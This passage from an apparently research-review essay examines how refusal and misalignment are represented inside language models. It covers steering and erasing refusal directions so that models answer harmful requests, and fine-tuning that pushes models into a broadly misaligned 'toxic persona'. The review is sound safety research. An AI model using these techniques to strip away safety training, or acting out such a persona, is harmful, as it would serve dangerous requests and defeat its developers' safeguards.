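| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not steered | 97% | 92% | 99% |
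| Original model, steered | 3% | 41% | 11% |
| Control for the projection, steered | 66% | 37% | 14% |
| Projection, steered | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| Control for the bottleneck, steered | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| Bottleneck, steered | 95% | 82% | 23% |

Compression clearly had an effect that the extra training alone didn't, although the bottleneck helped Qwen only a little. However, the projection cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, from 24% to 2% in Llama, from 51% to 15% in Gemma and from 82% to 28% in Qwen. The bottleneck lowered accuracy much less in Llama (to 21%) and Gemma (to 45%), but about as much as the projection in Qwen (to 28%).

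The protection probably didn't come from having fewer dimensions. Neither method shrinks the model's hidden dimension, because the projection affects only one head in 32 and activations return to full length right after the bottleneck. The effect also depended heavily on where the compression was applied, which it shouldn't have if the number of dimensions were what mattered. When Teo and colleagues moved the same bottleneck from the first layer of Llama to the last, refusal under steering fell from 95% to 45%, which is below the control. Moving the projection to other heads gave results between 55% and 91%.

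The compressed models could also still be steered towards refusal. Steering made the Qwen model with the projection refuse 76% of harmless requests, up from 12%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, which the fine-tuning on refusals would encourage.

Separability doesn't explain the results well either. A probe for harmful prompts became less accurate after compression in Llama and Gemma, as Teo and colleagues expected. In Qwen, its accuracy fell only slightly, even though compression raised refusal under steering from 14% to 89%.

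The protection was also specific to steering. Against an automated prompt-based attack, the bottleneck made no real difference to Llama (the attack succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 42% for the original model), and the projection made it more vulnerable (53%).

### Size and width are not the only differences

Comparisons within a family of models avoid some of the problems of comparing GPT-2 with Llama. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran abstracts of papers from six scientific fields through 11 models. For each pair of fields, they fitted a linear classifier to see whether a flat boundary could separate the activations. Within each family, larger models separated the fields better. In two of the larger models, most pairs of fields remained separable after heavy masking of specialist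 vocabulary, so their separation didn't depend on a few specialist words.

Some of the trend could appear even if the models represented no concept, because a linear rule fits any set of points more easily in a wider space. Saglam and colleagues excluded fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts, reasoning that sets smaller than the hidden dimension are trivially separable, but this cutoff may be too low. If two fields have 4,000 abstracts each and the labels are shuffled, there is no concept to find. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the chance that a flat boundary still separates the 8,000 points perfectly, assuming they have no special arrangement. That chance is practically zero in 3,584 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 9B, but about 98% in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

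So noise alone can produce a sharp break as model width increases. The effect depends on the number of points. With 20,000 abstracts from each of two fields, the maximum in this study, random labels would not be perfectly separable in any of the 11 models.

Testing a probe on new prompts mostly removes this problem, because a rule that fits noise doesn't carry over to them. The emotion probes of Teo and colleagues passed such a test. But a probe can still succeed by relying on a superficial feature that the old and new prompts share. Saglam and colleagues gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence of about 15 tokens asking for step-by-step reasoning. The two versions were linearly separable more consistently than the scientific fields were. A probe for harmfulness could also rely on vocabulary or phrasing, and larger models may keep more of that detail in their activations.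 Marks and Tegmark guarded against this better by testing their probes on different topics and sentence forms.

Even within a family, models differ in more than width. From the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest, the hidden dimension roughly doubles, from 768 to 1,600, while the layers increase from 12 to 48 and the parameters twelvefold. Across families, the training data also differ. GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 4,096 dimensions but date from 2021, 2023 and 2024, so any difference in separability between them can't be due to width. EleutherAI's Pythia models were trained on the same text at every size, which removes the difference in data, but they have had no safety training, so there is little refusal to measure.

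### Safety concepts

These studies found trends with size for truth, emotion and scientific field, which makes a similar trend for safety concepts plausible. But models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers don't always post-train small and large models the same way. A cleaner refusal direction in a larger model could therefore come from more thorough safety training rather than from size.

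Saglam and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts form separable clusters in several safety-trained models, but this doesn't show that the clusters move further apart as models get larger.

Teo and colleagues report that harmful and harmless prompts are less separable in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct than in larger models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. On their account, this should make the small model harder to steer, but their small comparison gives no sign that it did. After steering, the small model refused only 1% of harmful requests, compared with 11% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and steering in the other direction made both models refuse 91% of harmless ones. They don't give the small model's refusal rates without steering, so it may have refused fewer harmful requests to begin with.

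## Does refusal rest on one direction, and does that change with size?

If larger models are easier to flip because their safety concepts are concentrated, refusal should rest on as few directions in a large model as in a small one. The idea that it rests on only one comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34), Gemma (2 and 7), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70) and Llama 3 (8 and 70). For each model, they computed the difference in means at many layers and token positions, and kept the direction that had the most effect on a small validation set.

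### Necessary and sufficient

They concluded that this direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. It was necessary in that erasing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the direction was erased, but complied with many of them afterward. It was sufficient in that adding it made a model refuse harmless requests too. With the direction added, Gemma 7B answered a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

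A direction can be necessary and sufficient for refusal without being the only such direction. A model might have several that each stop refusal when erased. But necessity is evidence against a full backup, since a second signal that could trigger refusal alone would have kept the model refusing after the first was erased.

The intervention had few side effects. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its original result. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Preliminary experiments found no change in the models' personality. Because the models lost their refusals without flipping, the experiment measures how concentrated refusal is but gives little evidence about how easily a model becomes broadly misaligned.

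Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They also warn that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for refusal directions, optimising directly for the effect on the model's answers. They found many that worked, arranged in what they call cones.

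Picture two perpendicular arrows that both govern refusal. The arrows between them fill a quarter of a plane, and each is a mixture of the two with no negative amounts. Three perpendicular arrows enclose a solid corner in the same way. In general, the cone contains every direction

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular, at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero, and $N$ is the cone's dimension. To check a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and erased each one separately. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all seven models they tested, though in the smallest Gemma model the weakest directions worked much less well at five.

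Erasing any one of these refusal directions is enough to make the model answer harmful requests, so the others don't compensate for its loss. The truth directions that Yu and colleagues found don't compensate for one another either.

A cone could appear even if refusal depends on a single direction. Erasing another direction at an angle $\theta$ to it would remove a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the refusal signal. For perpendicular directions these shares add up to at most 1, so if erasing any one of five such directions stops refusal, losing a fifth of the signal must be enough to stop it. A cone with more dimensions would then mean that a smaller loss is enough. This would also explain why the edges of a cone lose their effect first, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed, since the edges could lie furthest from the direction that refusal depends on.

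However, Wollschläger and colleagues also found evidence of several refusal mechanisms. Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate, because later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer.

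They found several directions that met this condition, at least approximately, and still affected refusal. Each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together had a greater effect, and erasing four or more had a greater effect than erasing the difference in means. This looks like partial redundancy, with several mechanisms each contributing something. But the comparison across model sizes was about cones, so it doesn't show that larger models have more independent mechanisms.

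### What happens in larger models

That comparison used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At every size, the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the cone gained dimensions, but they declined more slowly in the larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that larger models appear to support higher-dimensional cones. They suggest that a wider activation space has more room for distinct refusal directions. The hidden dimension is 1,536 in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest.

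The number of dimensions alone can't be the limit, because five perpendicular directions fit easily into 1,536 dimensions. Width might still matter if other concepts crowd the smaller space more, making a refusal direction harder to change without disturbing them.

If extra directions worked as backups, erasing a single direction should do less in larger models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports this weaker effect for Qwen 3, the generation after Qwen 2.5. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers after researchers erased only the difference-in-means direction.

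| Family | Parameters, in billions | Harmful answers after erasure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first generation | 7, 14, 72 | 79%, 84%, 78% | Arditi and colleagues |
| Llama 2, default system prompt | 7, 13, 70 | 23%, 7%, 4% | Arditi and colleagues |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 7, 13, 70 | 80%, 61%, 63% | Arditi and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 7, 14 | 53%, 69%, 69%, 76% | Wollschläger and colleagues |
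| Qwen 3 | 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 80%, 51%, 7%, 6% | Winninger |

The effect has no common trend with model size. As models get larger, it stays roughly flat in the first Qwen generation, rises in Qwen 2.5, and falls in Llama 2 and Qwen 3. The three studies used different test prompts and judges, so the trend within a row is more reliable than a comparison between rows.

Some of the rise in Qwen 2.5 may come from answer quality rather than refusal. Larger models tend to write more capable answers, and the judge in that study was designed to give little credit to empty ones.

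In Llama 2, the effect of erasing the refusal direction depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the default prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the model kept refusing most harmful requests even after the erasure. Erasure would also have removed anything the prompt added along that direction, so the prompt must have worked through another mechanism. This mechanism acts like a backup, and seems to have been at least as effective in the larger models. A separate study, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), also found that steering changed refusal less in larger Llama 2 models.

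The fall in Qwen 3 is much steeper. Part of it comes from the smallest model, which was fragile in general. Erasing random directions raised its rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%. But erasing random directions didn't make the larger models comply, so fragility doesn't explain the drop from 51% to 7%.

Winninger also erased sets of three and five directions found with the study's own method. With five, the rate was 92% in the 4-billion model, 73% in the 8-billion model and 19% in the 14-billion model. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. That fits the 8-billion model well, but for the 14-billion model it's equally possible that the method missed the directions that matter.

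There are two reasons to suspect it did. First, Winninger chose layers by how accurately the method separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is a poor predictor of causal effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which examines refusals to answer factual questions, reports a probe that separated the classes as well as any other candidate but had the least effect on behaviour. Second, Qwen 3 models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the directions came from the last token of the prompt. A model could recognise the harm again hundreds of tokens later and represent it differently there.

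The 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 both have a hidden dimension of 5,120, but erasing one direction produced harmful answers 76% of the time in Qwen 2.5 and 6% in Qwen 3. Differences in measurement probably don't account for most of this gap, because both studies also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and got similar results, 69% and 65%. So neither the number of parameters nor the hidden dimension determines how much refusal depends on one direction. The most likely explanation is training, which for Qwen 3 included learning to reason at length.

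Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined the effect of training more directly, with model size held fixed. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the refusal direction reflected how the refusals in the training data began. When they all began in similar ways, the training gradients pointed in few directions, and refusal became concentrated along them. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings could spread the changes to the model over more directions and make refusal harder to remove by erasure.

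This experiment comes closer to testing the hypothesis than the size comparisons do, because it varies concentration while keeping size the same. It supports the claim that a more concentrated concept is easier to remove, though only for refusal and in one small model. It also points to another way that differences in post-training could look like an effect of size, since a developer might train its large and small models on differently worded refusals.

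### Different directions with the same effect

Most of these studies treat refusal as a response to harmful requests, but models also decline when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

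Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The test set was built so that the unmodified models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. With ten of them, the steered models refused 88% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 85% to 100% of the harmless ones. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which worked in Gemma but had a weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen. The style of refusal differed more, with some directions producing moral objections and others a reminder that the model isn't human.

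The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that refuses nearly everything leaves little room for differences. Erasing a single direction usually stopped only a minority of refusals. It stopped at most 14% in Gemma and 39% in Llama, though a few directions in Qwen had a much stronger effect. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

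A shared component would explain both results. Suppose each of the 11 directions is an equal mix of one common direction and a part of its own, which gives every pair a cosine of 0.5. Adding any one of them moves the model along the common direction at 71% of the full rate, and adding more of it makes up the difference. Erasure can't be scaled up this way, so erasing one direction removes only half of the common signal. Averaging all 11 mostly cancels their individual parts, so erasing the average removes 92% of the common signal.

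Joad and colleagues found something similar with sparse autoencoders, which showed a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a style or subject. The single direction of the original study may owe some of its power to the variety of harmful prompts behind it. The result also makes the thin-margin explanation of cones less likely, at least for Llama 3 8B, which appears in both studies. If refusal often survives the loss of about half its common signal, losing a fifth shouldn't be enough to stop it. (Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts of each kind per direction, so noise in the estimates may have weakened the individual erasures too.)

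The number of dimensions refusal seems to occupy also depends on which refusals one studies. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations behind mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful ones. Comparing models of different sizes could therefore be misleading if the larger model refuses a different mix of requests.

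Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where they think richer or more redundant circuitry might separate the directions they observed. The largest model in the original single-direction study had 72 billion parameters, and no comparable measurement of refusal directions in a larger model appears to have been published.

### Recognising harm without refusing

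A model that stops refusing may still represent a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token after it. They used three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that a model wrongly accepted still mostly grouped with other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it wrongly refused grouped with harmless ones. After the formatting tokens, prompts grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse them. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction after the formatting tokens had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

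This suggests that the model first registers what kind of request it has received, then uses that and other cues to decide how to respond. An intervention that breaks the second step can leave the first intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. They found that the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal barely changed, however many examples they used. They report a similar result for the representation of refusal, so the fine-tuning may have changed how the model uses these signals rather than the signals themselves.

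Other models show a similar separation, though not always at every layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the harm direction was almost perpendicular at every layer to the change in activations that accompanied refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, *HARC* (2026) found the harm and refusal directions tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

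The signal at the end of a request may reflect more than the model's judgement of harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) argues that such readings mix the model's judgement of the request with its plan for the reply, and that detection scores can't be used to separate the two. Refusal also doesn't always depend on harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

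A probe for harmful prompts may therefore be measuring the wrong concept for testing the hypothesis. A larger model could separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly without the step from recognition to refusal becoming easier to break. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Their three models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether recognition and refusal become more separate in larger models.

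## Does fine-tuning flip a model through a persona direction?

Removing refusal doesn't flip a model, so a flip must involve something else, and the leading candidate is a persona direction. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning without deciding beforehand which concept to look for.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

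They trained their sparse autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, using ordinary pre-training text. It works on the middle layer and uses 64 of its 2.1 million features for each token. They then ran the finished chat model on 44 prompts that might bring out misbehaviour, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and recorded each feature's average activity. They repeated this with nine fine-tuned versions of the model, each trained on bad answers in one domain, such as health, law or car maintenance.

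The difference between the two averages shows how much fine-tuning raised each feature. Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 features with the largest increases. Since a feature can rise without causing misalignment, they next steered the original GPT-4o with each one, at strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction along these features reduced their misalignment.

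The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activates on prompts that tell the model to play a character without limits. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

This supports the prediction that narrow fine-tuning moves a model along a direction it already had. But an autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning can only describe the change in terms of old features, so this method would have missed any new direction that fine-tuning also created. The steering does show that the old features are enough to cause misbehaviour.

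The evidence for concentration is weaker, because the ten features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it state more falsehoods. Steering with a satire feature did increase falsehoods. Models fine-tuned on different data also activated different mixtures of the ten features.

Another experiment mixed good and bad training data in varying proportions. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A threshold like the one in the toy model of refusal would produce this pattern, because the activations could shift without changing the behaviour until they crossed it.

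### Flipping a model without safety training, and flipping it back

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query, including harmful ones. It flipped about as much as the ordinary version. If safety training made models easier to flip by sharpening their concept of good conduct, the helpful-only version should have flipped less. Any sharpness that makes models easier to flip must therefore come from pre-training or from the post-training that both versions shared.

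Reinforcement learning gave a different result. A grader rewarded o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, for inaccurate answers. Both versions became misaligned, but the helpful-only one became substantially more so. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If it rarely gives harmful answers, the grader has few to reinforce.

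They also point out that a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example of bad advice. Rewards can still produce broad misalignment, which suggests to them that the model already has a representation of it. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in some of the misaligned reasoning models' chains of thought. This is suggestive, but a chain of thought may not reflect what drives a model's answers.

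The flip was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned and fully suppressed the misalignment by training it further on 200 benign samples. After 35 training steps with four examples each, misalignment had already fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. This appears to be the quick reversal that the LessWrong post cites.

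This fits the prediction that an easy flip is easy to reverse, although the comparison doesn't control for answer length. But on a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour was still above its original level after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have suppressed the persona while leaving more of the narrow skill in place.

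### Persona features in open models

GPT-4o is only one model, and outsiders can't examine its activations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They improved the comparison by subtracting the features of a model fine-tuned on good advice in the same domain, so that changes due to the domain would cancel out.

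Again, fine-tuning on bad advice raised features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and lowered features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. From the features that changed most, Vetter and colleagues chose 126 whose descriptions sounded relevant and steered the models with each. Of these, 25 caused coherent misalignment. Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. In the three smaller models, the best rates for the random features averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features.

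How much fine-tuning raised a feature's activation didn't predict how well the feature worked for steering. So the features that best indicate a flip aren't necessarily the ones that cause it. Tiwari and colleagues found something similar for truthfulness.

The strongest feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. In the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models, the best features reached 16% to 35%. This gap can't be attributed to size, because the models also come from different families and generations and have different autoencoders, and even the three smaller models differ from one another by up to a factor of two.

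Vetter and colleagues then looked for the source of the features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the 23 features they analysed. Documents near the top included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and mocking opinion pieces. The companies behind the four models haven't published their training data, so these documents only show the kind of text the features respond to.

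Fine-tuning on these documents moved 21 of the 23 features in the expected direction. Yet when Vetter and colleagues turned documents for three of the features into questions and answers, keeping the human-written content, the models became incoherent more readily than they became misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When another model wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, misalignment reached 10.4% in one fine-tuned model, and the answers stayed mostly coherent. The same procedure with random documents gave a rate of 4.0% in that fine-tuned model.

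Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this view, a sharp villain direction wouldn't make a model easy to flip unless the training data also linked the villain to the assistant. Misaligned answers can also appear without the persona. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on benign human-written data and got some muddled, misaligned answers with little activity in the toxic persona feature.

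### One misaligned persona or several

If every flip used the same direction, researchers could measure its sharpness once per model and compare the results. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for a common direction. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers took the mean difference between one fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and erasing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Soligo and colleagues also found vectors for specific kinds of misalignment.

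Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested a direction of the same type in Qwen2.5-32B. They extracted it from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, and one of the four training runs could not be used because its model gave too few misaligned answers to define a direction. But the second model was never trained on the bad data, so the direction itself must have caused the extra misalignment.

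Drake and Eberstadt also erased a direction from a model misaligned by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers, from about 21% to 10%, while erasing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Erasing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made more answers incoherent. They count incoherent answers as not misaligned, so some of that drop may not be an improvement.

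Unlike Soligo and colleagues, Drake and Eberstadt found that a direction from one kind of flip didn't undo another. Erasing the direction found in the insecure-code model didn't remove the misalignment that came from training on medical advice. They also compared directions from four datasets after whitening, which rescales the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, unrelated vectors can look similar because activations vary so much along some directions in any text. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. The highest whitened cosine, between code and medical advice, was 0.27. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs explain little of the difference between datasets.

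The disagreement affects any comparison across model sizes. If each dataset has its own misaligned persona, with only some overlap, a model has no single persona whose sharpness can be measured. A comparison would have to hold both the dataset and the model family constant, and even then a larger model might use a different persona from a smaller one.

### A new push or a return to the base model

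Fine-tuning could also flip a model by weakening the post-training that made it an assistant, without needing to strengthen a villain persona. *Re-emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues for this account and interprets an alignment-related direction as the return of earlier misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the two accounts in the same models. They used the difference between the chat model and its base model as one direction and the misaligned persona as another. Fine-tuning moved the chat model back towards the base model by about the same amount in every condition, whether the code was secure or insecure (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80). Movement towards the persona and misalignment both appeared only in models trained with LoRA on insecure code.

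This is good evidence that erosion of post-training isn't enough to cause a flip, at least for insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B. It is weaker evidence on whether erosion contributes. All the fine-tuning used plain text without the usual chat formatting, which may itself have pushed every model towards the base model. A flip might require both losing the assistant and gaining a persona, and the experiment included no models that gained the persona with their post-training intact.

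### Why training takes the broad route

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) addresses why a model trained only on insecure code also learns to be malicious about everything else. According to Drake and Eberstadt, its answer is that broad misalignment gives a lower training loss and is the more stable solution. To misbehave in only one domain, a model has to learn both the bad behaviour and where not to apply it. This fits the earlier argument about gradients, in which a component that all examples share grows faster than one specific to a single example.

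Drake and Eberstadt add that whether fine-tuning flips a model through a persona direction depends on how many parameters it trains. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA with a rank of 32, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. In single runs at different ranks, misalignment fell steadily as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank one to 1.3% at rank 64. The model also moved less along the persona direction as the rank rose, and under full fine-tuning it moved the opposite way.

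They propose that a low-rank adapter has too few independent directions to learn the skill of writing insecure code separately, so it relies on an existing persona that tends to produce such code. Full fine-tuning can build the skill without that persona. In support, they found that misalignment under full fine-tuning stayed below 1% at every checkpoint while the model learned to write insecure code, so there was no early rise that later training suppressed.

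They also measured how the training loss changes as activations move towards the persona. Before fine-tuning, the slope of the loss on insecure code was −0.52 towards the persona and near zero in a random direction, so moving towards the persona would help the model fit the data. After full fine-tuning, the slope towards the persona had shrunk to −0.004.

However, the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so about 70% of the persona's apparent usefulness is unrelated to vulnerabilities. Nadaf's comparison of insecure and educational code had a similar result. The reversal under full fine-tuning isn't specific to bad data either, because models trained on secure code also moved slightly against the persona.

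Full fine-tuning doesn't prevent flips in general. The table shows its results on four harmful datasets. Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for how explicitly harmful they were, and measured the size of the persona slope at the end of training.

| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned answers | Size of persona slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
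| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The slope orders the datasets correctly, unlike explicit harmfulness. With only four datasets, a meaningless measure would get the order right one time in 24, and Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative. They propose that medical advice lies closer to broad misalignment in the model's representations than insecure code does, so learning it leads to broad misalignment even when the method has plenty of capacity.

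GPT-4o is hard for this account to explain because full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to misalignment in GPT-4o, but they can't measure that distance, and their geometric measure is weak even in Qwen. Until someone measures distance independently, it could be used to explain almost any result.

If the account is right, how easily a model flips depends both on how sharp its persona is and on what else training could do to fit the data. A larger model might have a cleaner persona and still flip less because it can learn the narrow skill more easily. That would fit Gan and Isola's finding that weight changes have narrower effects in larger models.

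### Pushing back during training

Another way to test the persona's role is to interfere with it while the model learns, as Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did in *Persona Vectors*. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method adds the vector for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning, which cancels the pressure on the model to acquire that trait. Chen and colleagues also used projections onto such vectors to screen training data.

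Adding a bad trait during training can limit how much of it the model learns. Suppose a dataset fits best when the model sits at position 5 along the persona direction, and the model starts at 0. If we add 3 throughout training, the weights only need to supply 2, and the model stays at 2 when we stop adding. If we subtract 3 instead, the weights have to supply 8, and the model ends up at 8.

Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction in Qwen2.5-7B during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, with an increase in all three training runs. When they used random directions of the same length instead, misalignment was 16% to 19%. The model evidently compensated for the subtraction, which is strong evidence that learning from this dataset involves the persona direction.

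In Qwen2.5-32B, however, erasing the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Drake and Eberstadt take the contrast as a sign that removing the direction works when the training data are covertly harmful but can backfire when they are openly harmful. But the two interventions also differ. Training can compensate for subtraction by shifting the model along the direction, whereas erasure resets the model's position to zero whatever the weights produce, so training gains nothing from the shift. The experiments also used different model sizes and training methods, and Drake and Eberstadt didn't try erasure with medical advice.

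They also find it puzzling that steering a 7-billion-parameter model towards the persona while training it on insecure code didn't make it misaligned. The arithmetic above predicts this, because training needs to change the weights less when the vector is already added.

The framing of the training data can also remove the incentive to strengthen the persona. Drake and Eberstadt used a method called inoculation, which framed the insecure code during training as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, and the model barely moved along the persona direction. So the intent that the data imply and the persona that training strengthens may be two descriptions of one process, in which the implied intent determines how useful the persona is.

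### Do the personas stay distinct?

All of this assumes that fine-tuning moves the assistant towards another persona and leaves the set of personas intact. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell personas apart.

Researchers asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a questionnaire on moral values ten times as each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%. Across four model families, both kinds of training made the same character's answers less consistent, and insecure code had the larger effect. GPT-4o still followed simple formatting instructions perfectly, so a general failure to obey the prompt doesn't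 explain its results.

Costa and Vicente then examined activations in Qwen3-235B, using 1,000 characters. For each layer, they calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance, the ratio is 10. Moving every character by the same amount wouldn't change it, so a simple shift towards a villain direction predicts no effect.

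At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. Training on secure code lowered it by about 7 percentage points less. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point. Costa and Vicente trained one model per condition, and both fine-tuned models were badly incoherent on open questions, scoring 51 and 46 out of 100, compared with 99 for the original. So the evidence for a change in geometry is weak, and most of it comes from the final layer.

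The ratio can also fall without personas merging. In the example with ten equal directions, doubling the variance along one of them lowers the ratio from 10 to 9.3, but no distinction disappears and the characters differ more along that direction. The questionnaire results partly fit this explanation, since the characters' average answers moved further apart after training on insecure code, by 70% on average. If the direction that grew separated good characters from bad ones, fine-tuning would have sharpened this concept, and "collapse" would be the wrong word. Costa and Vicente don't identify the directions that changed.

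Either way, these measurements describe models after they have flipped, while the hypothesis is about whether having more distinct personas beforehand made the flip easier.

### Persona sharpness across sizes

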